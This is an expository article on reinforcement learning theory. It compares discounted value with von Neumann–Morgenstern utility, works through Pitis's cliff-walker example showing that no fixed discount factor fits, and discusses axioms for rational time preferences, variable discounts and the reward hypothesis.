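# Value and utility under suboptimal policies, and whether general-purpose agents can act optimally

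## What do "value" and "utility" mean for an agent that acts over time?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, agents learn by acting and collecting numerical rewards. Researchers usually judge such an agent by its value, the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Decision theorists use a different number, utility, which represents how strongly someone prefers one course of events to another. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) proves that for a broad class of rational preferences, there are rewards that make value equal utility whenever the agent behaves perfectly. When it behaves less than perfectly, value and utility can differ, and can even rank two courses of action in opposite orders. This leaves open what we can learn from value about imperfect behaviour.

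### Rewards, policies and value

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some *state*, a description of its situation that contains everything about the past that matters for the future, and it takes an *action*. The environment then *transitions* to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent receives a *reward*, a single number that also depends on the state and the action. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by a fixed *discount factor* γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if received now, 9 if received one step later, and 8.1 if received two steps later.

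A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action, or probabilities over several actions, in each state. A *stationary* policy applies the same rule at every step, while a non-stationary one may change with time or with what has happened so far. For example, suppose a controller runs a pump at one of two settings. High earns a reward of 10 per step, low earns 6, and neither affects the pump's future, so the model needs only one state. "Always high" is a stationary policy. "Low once, then high forever" is non-stationary because the action changes after the first step even though the state is the same.

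The value of a policy π from a starting state s is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

V(s, π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …]

Here R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ is the reward at the next, and E is the average over all chance events, weighted by their probabilities. If the rewards stay within some limit, a γ below 1 keeps the infinite sum finite. For a pump that is always on high, with γ = 0.9, the sum is 10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. About 65 of those 100 points come from the first ten steps.

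There is a shorter route to the same number. After one step under a stationary policy the agent faces the same kind of problem again, so the value of a state must equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

V(s, π) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′, π)]

where a is the action that π assigns to s, and s′ is the next state. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For the pump it reads V = 10 + 0.9V, which again gives 100. The equation also works backwards. Anyone who knows that the pump is worth 100 now and 100 a step later can compute 100 − 0.9 × 100 and recover the reward of 10. Pitis's proof relies on this backward step.

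The figure of 100 depends heavily on γ. With γ = 0.99 the same pump is worth 1,000, and Pitis points out that moving from 0.990 to 0.991 adds more than 10% to the value of a constant positive reward. He also observes that researchers have mostly defended the fixed discount factor on practical grounds, because it makes theorems easier to state and has worked for games and other tasks with clear objectives. Nobody had shown that it suits general-purpose preferences. Yet much of the field relies on a similar assumption. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated it as the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

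### Utility

Value starts from rewards and yields a ranking of policies. Utility starts from a ranking and yields numbers. The theory goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 considered a person choosing among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists their four conditions on the person's preferences:

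- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some chance mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with a coin toss. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", whatever the coin's bias.

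Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Philosophers dispute the conditions. For example, some goods seem impossible to compare, which is a reason to doubt completeness, and outcomes of infinite worth are a reason to doubt continuity. Pitis assumes all four conditions, in an equivalent form that uses strict preference, and does not argue for most of them. His results therefore hold for preferences that already meet the conditions.

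The function u is not unique. Anyone may multiply it by a positive constant and add another constant without changing a single choice, much as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. What it preserves is the relative size of intervals. On the LessWrong forum's reference page *utility function*, the example is an agent for whom the step from vanilla ice cream to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla. Utilities of 0, 5 and 8 fit that description, and two ways of rescaling them have quite different effects:

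| | No ice cream | Vanilla | Chocolate | Even chance of chocolate or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 0 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Doubled, plus 10 | 10 | 20 | 26 | 18 |
| Squared | 0 | 25 | 64 | 32 |

Doubling the numbers and adding 10 leaves vanilla ahead of the gamble. Squaring them keeps the three sure outcomes in order but puts the gamble ahead of vanilla, so the expected value of the squared numbers no longer represents the same preferences. Pitis (2023) makes the general point in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that only the preferences are basic and utility is one way of writing them down.

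A utility of 100 is thus not "twice as good" as a utility of 50 in any absolute sense, and the size of the difference between them depends on the unit. But permissible rescaling preserves their order, so if one course of action ranks higher than another by utility and lower by value, rescaling cannot remove the conflict.

### Why utility attaches to a prospect

An agent that acts indefinitely has no single outcome, such as ice cream, to rank. One could instead rank trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) or policies. Pitis rejects both because, without further assumptions, the same person could strictly prefer one option to another and also strictly prefer the second to the first. Expected utility theory does not apply to such preferences.

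A trajectory is hard to evaluate because every chance event in it has already been resolved. For example, one driver overtakes on a blind bend, meets nobody and gets home early, while another waits behind a tractor and gets home late. The first driver got the better outcome but made the worse decision. The sequence of events alone doesn't determine whether to compare outcomes or decisions, and to judge the risk an evaluator would also have to guess how the first driver would have coped with an oncoming lorry. In his 2023 paper, Pitis adds that people often consider what might have happened when they judge what did.

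A policy has no single value on its own, because its value depends on where the agent starts. "Take the coast road" may be a good rule for a driver who starts in one town and a bad one for a driver who starts in another, so we can't say whether it is better than "take the motorway" without knowing the starting point.

Pitis therefore attaches utility to a *prospect*, which is a starting state together with the policy the agent follows from it, with all chance events still unresolved. U(s, π) is the prospect's utility and V(s, π) is its value in some MDP, so one can compare the two directly. The definition assumes what he calls Markov preference, which means that preferences over prospects don't depend on the time or on how the agent reached state s. Where this assumption fails, a modeller can restore it by adding the relevant history to the state.

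Preferences of this kind are hard to observe, because a real agent only ever chooses among prospects that begin in its current state. To compare prospects with different starting points, Pitis uses a thought experiment in which the choice takes place behind a "veil of ignorance". He concedes that there is no obvious way to elicit such preferences in practice, so utility in his sense is hard to measure.

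Bowling and colleagues instead define preferences over probability distributions of finite histories, without reference to the environment, so the goal comes first and the agent has to work out how to reach it. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onward, the histories it tends to produce are at least as good. Separating the goal from the environment is attractive, but the approach assumes that preferences over histories obey the conditions of expected utility theory, which Pitis doubts.

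### Optimal policies and regret

An *optimal policy* is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has one, and always a stationary one. Write V*(s) for its value from state s. The *regret* of a policy is what it loses by comparison:

regret = V*(s) − V(s, π)

For the pump, "always high" is optimal and has a value of 100. "Always low" has a value of 60, so its regret is 40. A controller that tosses a fair coin at every step averages a reward of 8 per step, which gives it a value of 80 and a regret of 20. One that runs low once and high from then on has a value of 6 + 0.9 × 100 = 96 and a regret of 4. The last three are *suboptimal policies*, a term that covers any policy that is not optimal, however small its regret.

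The definition also counts mistakes in states the policy never reaches. A chess program might play perfectly from the opening position and still blunder in positions that its play never reaches. Its policy is suboptimal, although its regret from the opening position is zero. Regret is a difference between two values. The agent's loss of *utility* is a separate quantity, U*(s) − U(s, π), where U*(s) is the utility of the optimal policy.

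### Other uses of the two words

"Value" and "utility" have other meanings elsewhere. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) summarize prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, in which the "value function" applies to gains and losses and is steeper for losses. Their "prospects" are gambles with a few possible outcomes. The forum post *Utility versus Reward function* contrasts a reward function, which covers the agent's past actions and observations, with a utility function over states of the world. The two are equivalent when the agent knows it will stop after a fixed number of steps, but only partly equivalent when it may go on forever. Notation also varies within reinforcement learning. Pitis used U in 2019 and V in 2023 for the same quantity. From here on, value (V) means the number that an MDP yields, and utility (U) means the number that represents the true preferences and serves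 as the standard for judging value.

### Pitis's two claims

Pitis proved that for each fixed discount factor, exactly one "optimizing MDP" has an optimal value equal to the optimal utility, even if the true preferences discount the future at a rate that varies with the state and the action. This equality is not guaranteed for other policies. In his example of an agent walking along a cliff, ranking two paths by value reverses their true order.

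He calls this potentially serious "because an agent may never find the optimal policy". As evidence, he points to humans, the only general-purpose agents he knew of in 2019, whose limited rationality psychologists and economists had documented at length. He also suggests that general-purpose preferences may be so complex that all intelligent agents, "present or future; human, artificial or alien", are bound to be suboptimal.

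These two claims need different evidence. The worry about missing the optimum has force if some agents settle on suboptimal policies whose value misleads anyone who relies on it. The conjecture about complex preferences covers every possible agent, and Pitis offers it as a possibility, without an argument. Findings about people can show that people fall short, but not that no other agent could do better. The strict definition of a suboptimal policy further complicates the conjecture, because an agent that errs only in states it never enters would count as suboptimal even though those errors lose it nothing.

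## What does the cliff example show?

Pitis introduces the mismatch between value and utility with an example small enough to work out by hand. An agent walks forever in one direction along the side of a cliff, on one of three parallel paths, one high, one in the middle and one low. At each step it can stay on its path or jump down one level, but it can never climb back up. The outcome of every move is certain. The example resembles Cliff Walking, a textbook gridworld, only in its setting. In Cliff Walking, stepping off the edge incurs a large penalty, whereas here the jumps are safe and lead to the best path.

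Pitis assigns utilities to seven prospects:

| Starting path | Stay forever | Go down to the low path at once | Wait one step, then go down |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Middle | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| Low | 100 | – | – |

Getting from the high path to the low path takes two jumps, one per step. The optimal policy is to jump whenever possible, and waiting a step loses 10 on either path. The middle path is the worst place to stay, but an agent on its way down is better off starting there than on the high path, because the low path is only one jump away.

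### Why no fixed discount factor fits

Suppose that an MDP with three states, one for each path, and a fixed discount factor γ did reproduce the table. By the Bellman equation, waiting one step and then going down is worth the reward for staying put plus γ times the value of going down from there. The table supplies every number except the reward:

High path: 60 = R(stay) + 70γ, so R(stay) = 60 − 70γ

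Middle path: 70 = R(stay) + 80γ, so R(stay) = 70 − 80γ

Once γ is chosen, the rewards and values are determined. An agent that stays on a path forever collects the same reward at every step, so its value, like the pump's, is that reward divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the reward for staying is −3 on the high path and −2 on the middle path, so the values of staying forever are −3 / 0.1 = −30 and −2 / 0.1 = −20. The true utilities are 50 and 0, so both values are too low and in the wrong order.

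Another choice of γ doesn't help. The reward for staying in the middle exceeds the reward for staying high by

(70 − 80γ) − (60 − 70γ) = 10 − 10γ = 10(1 − γ)

and dividing by 1 − γ leaves exactly 10. Whatever the discount factor, the middle path comes out 10 ahead of the high path, when it should be 50 behind:

| γ | Value of staying high forever | Value of staying in the middle forever |
|---|---|---|
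| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.875 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −30 | −20 |
| 0.99 | −930 | −920 |
| *True utility* | *50* | *0* |

A γ of 0.5 gives the right number for the high path and a γ of 0.875 gives the right number for the middle path, but no single γ gives both. If staying in the middle forever had a utility of 60 instead of 0, an MDP with γ = 0.5 would match the whole table.

Since utilities have no natural unit, a modeller might require only that the values rank the prospects in the same order as the utilities. This is possible for these seven prospects. With γ = 0.9, one set of rewards that works is 1 for staying high, 0 for jumping off the high path or staying in the middle, −7 for jumping off the middle path, and 3 for staying low.

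This fix fails once the agent may wait longer. In his supplement, Pitis calculates a utility of 61.25 for waiting two steps in the middle and then going down, which beats the 60 for waiting one step on the high path. After the first step of each plan, the agent in the middle still has one step to wait, which is worth 70, and the agent on the high path is about to go down, which is also worth 70. If an MDP assigns those continuations equal value, the first plan can have a higher value only if the reward for staying in the middle is higher than the reward for staying high. But then staying in the middle forever would also beat staying high forever, which is false. So no three-state MDP with a fixed γ can match even the order of all the utilities.

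### Where the error comes from

The cause is easier to see if the agent waits before going down. Pitis gives the utilities for waits of up to three steps, and the four-step figures continue the same pattern. The values are for γ = 0.9.

| Steps waited before going down | High: utility | High: value | Middle: utility | Middle: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
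| 2 | 55 | 51 | 61.25 | 61 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 42.9 | 53.6 | 52.9 |
| 4 | 51.25 | 35.6 | 46.9 | 45.6 |
| Forever | 50 | −30 | 0 | −20 |

On the high path, the first step of waiting lowers utility by 10 units, the second by 5 and the third by 2.5. Each reduction is half the previous one, so waiting forever lowers utility by only 20 in total. On the middle path, the first reduction is also 10, but each later one is 0.875 times the previous one, and the total is 80. The MDP has to apply a single factor to both paths. With γ = 0.9, the reductions are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, and they add up to 100 on either path.

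Value and utility therefore agree exactly for an agent that goes down at once or waits one step, and they diverge as the wait grows. The middle path stays 10 ahead in value however long the agent waits, but its lead in utility shrinks to about 1 after three steps, and after four the high path is ahead. Someone who checked the MDP only against the best plan and small departures from it would not notice this difference.

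### A choice the agent could face

Staying high forever and staying in the middle forever begin in different places, so no agent ever has to choose between them. One might conclude that the reversal is harmless. However, there is a similar reversal between two plans that both start on the high path:

| Plan from the high path | Utility | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay high forever | 50 | −30 |
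| Jump once, then stay in the middle forever | −2 | −20 |

The value of the second plan is the reward for the jump, which is 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, plus 0.9 times the −20 for staying in the middle, for a total of −20 again. Its utility of −2 also assumes that the jump discounts what follows by a factor of 0.9, as in Pitis's supplement. The seven utilities in the first table don't determine this factor. For a factor d, the plan's utility is 70 − 80d, which is below 50 whenever d is greater than 0.25. The reversal therefore holds unless a single jump reduces the weight of everything after it by at least three quarters.

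Suppose the agent has tried only these two plans and has not discovered the jump from the middle path to the low one. If it chooses by value, it jumps to the middle path, stays there, and loses 52 units of utility. For scale, the best and worst prospects in the first table differ by 100 units. An agent that knew about the second jump would go straight down to the low path and lose nothing.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) argues that a description of a task should be able to rank the inferior ways of behaving, not just identify the best one. The paper considers a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. If the task is just to reach the goal as quickly as possible, it doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the starting square, although most people would care a great deal which of the two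 they had. The cliff example has such a ranking, and a fixed γ cannot reproduce it.

### Are the preferences odd?

According to Pitis, the example shows that either the utilities are irrational or the model is inadequate. He sees nothing irrational in the utilities at first glance, and he later shows that they satisfy all seven of his conditions for rational preference. They can still look contrived, because he gives only the numbers, without a story behind them.

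A guitarist who tours with a band could have preferences with the same structure as the walker's, and few people would call her confused. She could one day build guitars in her own workshop, but the only way into the trade is a dull factory job, and she can't go back from the factory to the band or from the workshop to the factory. The workshop would be the best life for her, touring forever would be a good one, and staying in the factory forever would be a waste. Another year on tour delays the workshop, but she enjoys touring, and the longer she means to stay, the less it matters to her exactly when the workshop begins. She enjoys nothing about the factory, so each extra year there hurts almost as much as the last.

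Pitis (2023) uses a similar contrast between work and play. He discounts future play by a factor of 0.5 per step, because its pleasure belongs mostly to today, and future work by 0.9, because its benefits come later. When the two values are added, playing once and then working forever scores 3.2, working from the start scores 3.0, and playing forever scores 1.0. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same scores, so it ends up playing forever, the worst of the three plans. The cliff walker does not have this problem, since its discount depends on its path rather than on the kind of reward, and going down at once remains its best plan after each jump.

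There is a serious economic argument against the walker's preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the fixed discount factor to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who derived it in 1960 from the conditions that preferences depend on relative delays, not calendar dates, and that people prefer an earlier reward to an otherwise equal later one. A single factor cannot make a delay matter less on one path than on another, so anyone who holds the walker to Koopmans's theory must call its preferences irrational. Pitis replies that economists developed such theories for streams of income or consumption. Their assumptions rule out some of the ways one period can change the worth of another, and he sees no reason to apply them to every agent that acts over time. The guitarist is a fair example, since what she does while she waits changes how much the waiting matters.

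Economists often let the discount vary. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes many such models in the social sciences. In one, by Stachurski and Zhang, the discount factor depends on the state and only has to stay below 1 on average in the long run. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, adds investments and compounding as cases where an action can make the future count for more instead of less. These examples show that variable discounts are familiar and useful, but not that they are rational, because a model can be useful for describing people's mistakes. Whether the walker's preferences are rational depends on which conditions one accepts.

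### Is the description of the state too thin?

One could instead accept the preferences and object to the model's three states, which record only which path the agent is on. If the state also recorded how long the agent had been there, the reward for staying could change from step to step. The proof above would then fail, because it assumes that this reward is constant.

This diagnosis has good precedents. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. If the state covers only current requests and deliveries, no reward based on it can express this rule, so the missing information must be added to the state. Abel and colleagues describe a more abstract case with two states and two actions, in which a policy is acceptable only if it takes a different action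 in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable ones optimal. Bowling and colleagues report that later work showed a richer state removes this difficulty. For discounting, *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) finds that researchers have converged on enlarging the state as the main way to restore consistency.

Bowling and colleagues also show that the remedy works whenever preferences over histories satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory. The reward for each step can then be defined as the change in utility that the step causes, so the rewards always add up to the right total. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

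The coffee robot's state leaves out whether anyone asked for coffee, which its owner cares about. The cliff example differs in that Markov preference already holds with three states, and the modeller needs the longer record only if they want a fixed γ.

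## Which preferences over time are rational, and when can a reward function match them?

Whether the cliff walker is irrational depends on what rationality requires of an agent that acts over time. Pitis proposes seven axioms of rationality. They allow the discount to vary with the state and action, and the walker satisfies them all. They also ensure that an MDP with a fixed γ can reproduce the utility of an optimal policy, though not of every other policy.

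### The seven axioms

The first four axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, applied to lotteries over prospects. Because Pitis works with strict preference, he replaces completeness and transitivity with an equivalent pair, asymmetry and negative transitivity. Asymmetry means two lotteries can't each be better than the other. Negative transitivity means if A is no better than B, and B is no better than C, then A is no better than C. He keeps independence and continuity unchanged. The other three axioms are about acting over time.

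Under the fifth, *irrelevance of unrealizable actions*, an agent is indifferent between two policies that lead to the same events with the same probabilities from its current state. A chess program therefore loses no utility for blunders it would make only in positions it never reaches. Abel and colleagues had described a case in which the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that neither visits. No reward based on the current state and action can distinguish the two. But Bowling and colleagues point out that the two policies also produce identical histories, so an agent has no reason to prefer either one.

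The sixth, *dynamic consistency*, is the most important. Suppose an agent is about to take action a and is comparing two policies, Π and Ω, to follow afterwards. It is dynamically consistent if it prefers "a, then Π" to "a, then Ω" exactly when it would prefer Π to Ω after taking a. In a familiar violation given by Bowling and colleagues, someone would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 once the 100 days have passed.

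The later comparison comes before the agent learns which state its action led to, so Π need not be better in every state. For example, taking an umbrella on a walk can be the right plan even though it is a nuisance if it doesn't rain. Pitis argues that without strong assumptions of this kind, past behaviour would reveal little about future behaviour and learning would be impossible.

The seventh axiom, *horizon continuity*, is about plans that follow Π for n steps and then switch to Ω. As n grows, the utility of such a plan must approach the utility of following Π forever. On the cliff's high path, for example, the utility of waiting approaches 50, the utility of staying forever, as the wait gets longer.

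Pitis calls this a mild version of impatience, but it excludes some recognizable goals. Suppose the pump's owner cares only about its long-run average reward. Running it high for n steps and low forever after averages 6, however large n is, while running it high forever averages 10. The axiom also excludes a saver who gains from every extra year of saving before spending the money but gets nothing from saving forever, and so has no best plan.

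If an agent has an optimal policy, the last two axioms imply that it has a stationary one. Given an optimal policy that changes over time, the agent can apply its first-step rule once and then start the whole policy from the beginning. The agent then follows an optimal policy from the second step onward, so by dynamic consistency the new plan is at least as good as the old one. The same is true if the agent applies the first-step rule n times before starting the policy, and horizon continuity extends the result to using that rule forever.

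### How a variable discount follows

For a fixed state s and action a, we can score a plan that takes a in s and then follows Π by U(s, aΠ), its utility from s, or by E[U(s′, Π)], the expected utility of following Π from the state s′ that a leads to. By dynamic consistency, the two scores rank the possible continuations Π in the same order. Both are expected utilities, so they also rank gambles between continuations the same way.

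Two expected utilities that represent the same preferences can differ only by a positive affine transformation, so one score must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. Call the constant R(s, a) and the multiple Γ(s, a):

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

Because the argument fixed s and a and let Π vary, R and Γ can depend on s and a but not on Π. Γ is the *variable discount*. If one continuation is 10 units better than another, then taking a and continuing with the better one is 10Γ units better than taking a and continuing with the other. The Bellman equation of an MDP is the special case in which Γ equals the constant γ for every state and action.

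Nothing in the axioms forces that special case. Pitis shows that the values of any MDP satisfy all seven axioms, and he notes that the converse would have justified the MDP as the default model. The cliff is a counterexample. Staying on the high path has to satisfy two equations, one for waiting a step before going down and one for staying forever:

60 = R + 70Γ

50 = R + 50Γ

Subtracting gives 10 = 20Γ, so Γ is 0.5 and R is 25. The same method gives a Γ of 0.875 and an R of 0 for staying in the middle. The seven utilities leave some freedom in the other three actions, and Pitis sets their discounts to 0.9:

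| Action | R | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |

Two plans serve as a check. Waiting two steps in the middle and then going down has a utility of 0 + 0.875 × 70 = 61.25, as in the supplement. Starting on the high path, jumping once, waiting one step in the middle and then jumping again has a utility of −2 + 0.9 × 70 = 61. Waiting that one step on the high path instead gives only 60, so a walker who must wait one step should do it in the middle.

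Since every Γ in the table is below 1, the effect of the distant future fades and horizon continuity holds. The other axioms hold because the utilities obey the recursion and each lottery is valued at its expected utility. Calling the walker irrational therefore requires an eighth condition, such as Koopmans's requirement that only relative delays matter.

### Can the discount exceed 1?

The affine transformation only has to be positive, so Γ can exceed 1. A difference between two continuations then matters more to the agent before the action than after it. Horizon continuity is the only axiom that limits this, and it applies to whole prospects, not individual actions.

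Pitis changes the cliff to show the difference. A walker who tries to stay on the high path now slips down to the middle half the time, and the discount for trying to stay is 1.2 instead of 0.5. Suppose the walker keeps trying until it slips and then goes straight down to the low path. The utility X of this plan satisfies

X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80) = 73 + 0.6X

so X = 73 / 0.4 = 182.5. The sum stays finite because the walker has only an even chance of remaining on the high path, which turns the multiplier of 1.2 into an effective 0.6. Trying to stay is also now much better than jumping at once, which is still worth 70.

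Two economists, Richard Meyer in 1976 and Larry Epstein in 1983, had derived almost the same recursion but concluded that the discount can never exceed 1. They assigned utilities to trajectories and assumed that every conceivable trajectory has a utility within fixed bounds. If an action with a discount above 1 could repeat forever, its reward would have to be zero, because otherwise the sum of rewards along that trajectory would grow without limit. But with zero reward, each time the action was added to the front of another trajectory, it would multiply that trajectory's utility by the discount Γ. With enough repetitions, any nonzero utility would exceed the bounds.

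Pitis replies that trajectories are not the basic objects of preference in his framework, so they need not have bounded utilities. He also replies that many conceivable trajectories are impossible. For example, a chess player has no reason to evaluate a game in which White plays e4 on every move.

Only the first reply works for the modified cliff. Staying on the high path forever has probability zero, but long stays are possible. A walker who first slips on the 20th attempt, which happens about once in a million tries, collects total discounted rewards of about 7,700, and this total grows without limit as the stay gets longer. Anyone who requires a single bound on the value of every possible outcome will reject this example, whatever they think about impossible chess games. Pitis holds that a finite expected utility is enough.

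### The optimizing MDP

A fixed γ can't reproduce all of the walker's utilities, but it can reproduce the ones that matter to an agent that behaves perfectly. Write U*(s) for the utility of the optimal policy from s, and U*(s, a) for the utility of taking a once and behaving optimally from then on. Pitis picks any γ from 0 up to but not including 1 and defines the reward as

Rᵧ(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)]

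The subscript distinguishes this reward from the R of the true recursion. Applying the Bellman equation backward recovered the pump's reward from its value.

The proof that this works is short. When a is the optimal action, U*(s, a) is just U*(s), so rearranging the definition gives

U*(s) = Rᵧ(s, a) + γE[U*(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the optimal policy. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so the policy's value in the new MDP must equal its utility in every state. Taking any other action once and then following the optimal policy has a value of Rᵧ(s, a) + γE[U*(s′)], which is U*(s, a) by definition. No such action has a higher utility than the optimal one, so none has a higher value. A policy in an MDP is optimal if no single change of action can improve it, so the truly optimal policy is also optimal in the new MDP.

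The reward is also unique for each γ. Any MDP whose optimal values match both U*(s) and U*(s, a) has to satisfy U*(s, a) = Rᵧ(s, a) + γE[U*(s′)], and this equation has only one solution for Rᵧ. It is important to match both. If a modeller asked only for the right value in each state, the rewards for mistakes could be as low as they liked. Pitis calls the result the *optimizing MDP*. For the original cliff and γ = 0.9, its rewards are:

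| Action | U*(s, a) | U* of the next path | Rᵧ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the high path | 60 | 70 | 60 − 63 = −3 |
| Jump from high to middle | 70 | 80 | 70 − 72 = −2 |
| Stay on the middle path | 70 | 80 | 70 − 72 = −2 |
| Jump from middle to low | 80 | 100 | 80 − 90 = −10 |
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 | 100 − 90 = 10 |

The theorem guarantees that value equals utility when the agent follows the optimal policy or deviates from it only at the first step. The reason is visible on a graph that plots, for a single action, the worth of the whole plan against the worth of what follows. The true recursion gives a straight line with slope Γ, and the MDP gives one with slope γ. Pitis chooses the reward so that the lines cross where the continuation is optimal. For staying in the middle, the slopes are 0.875 and 0.9, and the lines cross at a continuation worth 80. If the walker stays there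 again, the continuation is worth only 70, so the utility is 61.25 but the value is 61.

The deviation has to come first. For example, if the modeller had chosen γ = 0.5, the reward for jumping off the high path would be 70 − 0.5 × 80 = 30. The plan of jumping, waiting one step in the middle and jumping again would then have a value of 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 65 but a utility of 61, even though it contains only one mistake.

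With γ = 0, the reward for each action would be U*(s, a), and an agent that maximised only its next reward would act optimally. But to write down these rewards, the modeller must already know the utility of optimal behaviour from every state. The theorem proves that a suitable reward function exists but does not provide a way to find it without first solving the problem.

### Preferences over histories

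Bowling and colleagues reach a similar recursion by another route. They start from preferences over histories and add one axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, to the usual four. Let t be a single step of experience, and let A and B be two histories that might follow it. If the discount for t is 0.5, the agent must be indifferent between these two gambles:

- a two-thirds chance of t followed by A, and a one-third chance of B alone
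- a two-thirds chance of t followed by B, and a one-third chance of A alone

In the first gamble, A is twice as likely as B but arrives a step late, and the discount of 0.5 cancels the advantage. In the second, B is twice as likely as A but arrives a step late. For other discounts, the delayed outcome has chance 1/(1 + γ) and the other has chance γ/(1 + γ), where γ may depend on the step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if they can be represented by a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step t, with u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

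This looks like Pitis's recursion, but here the discount lies between 0 and 1, and the upper limit is part of the axiom. Bowling and colleagues show that if they allow any discount from 0 upward, their axiom becomes equivalent to memorylessness, a condition Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed in 2022. Memorylessness means that putting the same event in front of two futures never changes which is better. This is close to dynamic consistency for histories, and on its own it gives no reason to limit the discount to 1.

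Both frameworks accept the original cliff walker. Bowling and colleagues exclude the version with a discount of 1.2 and accept the pump owner who cares only about the long-run average, while the other framework does the opposite in both cases. They accept the pump owner because they compare policies by which one is ahead from some length of history onward, and the policy with the higher average always gets ahead eventually. So neither set of axioms is a weaker form of the other.

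Bowling and colleagues conclude that the reward hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy their assumptions and axioms, and can fail for others. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that this settles the hypothesis on its own terms, but argues that the survival and reproduction of organisms are a different kind of goal from the ones the hypothesis was meant to capture. In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Abel and Ho are more cautious about whether the hypothesis is settled, although Abel also co-wrote the paper with Bowling. They regard a reward as notation that has meaning only through the preferences it represents. Bowling and colleagues connect rewards to preferences using particular assumptions about what it is to prefer a policy, and Abel and Ho suspect that many alternatives remain unexplored.

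### Objections to independence and continuity

A goal with a limit on risk can violate independence. Suppose a courier firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping the chance of a crash at or below 1%. The slow route earns 5 with no risk, and the fast route earns 10 with a 2% risk, so the firm chooses the slow one. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the courier goes out at all. The fast route's overall risk falls to 1%, within the limit, and it earns 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for the slow route. The firm therefore switches to the fast route, even though the coin toss applies equally to both routes.

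Bowling and colleagues use a more abstract example to show that constrained goals can violate both independence and continuity. Such goals are common in engineering, so the axioms exclude something people ask for. But the courier example also gives a reason to doubt the constraint. Once the courier is on the road, the fast route is exactly as dangerous as it was before the coin toss, so a firm that cares about crashes should find it odd that the toss made the route acceptable.

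Another objection is that independence treats an agent's own choices as lotteries. Choosing among several actions can be worth more than facing a fixed lottery over them, because the agent can still change its mind. In his 2026 paper, Pitis therefore limits the axiom to chance events in the environment. He defines lotteries over deterministic policies, with nature drawing the policy before anything happens, and the proof of the recursion holds unchanged for those policies. The variable discount can thus still be derived from a weaker form of independence than the one he assumed in 2019.

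Continuity is easier to give up. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. No mixture of this outcome and a good one is exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome, so continuity fails and representing the preferences takes a list of numbers instead of one. The first number measures the probability of staying safe, and the second measures ordinary utility, which only breaks ties. If the preferences are also memoryless, these lists follow a recursion like Pitis's, with a matrix in place of the discount.

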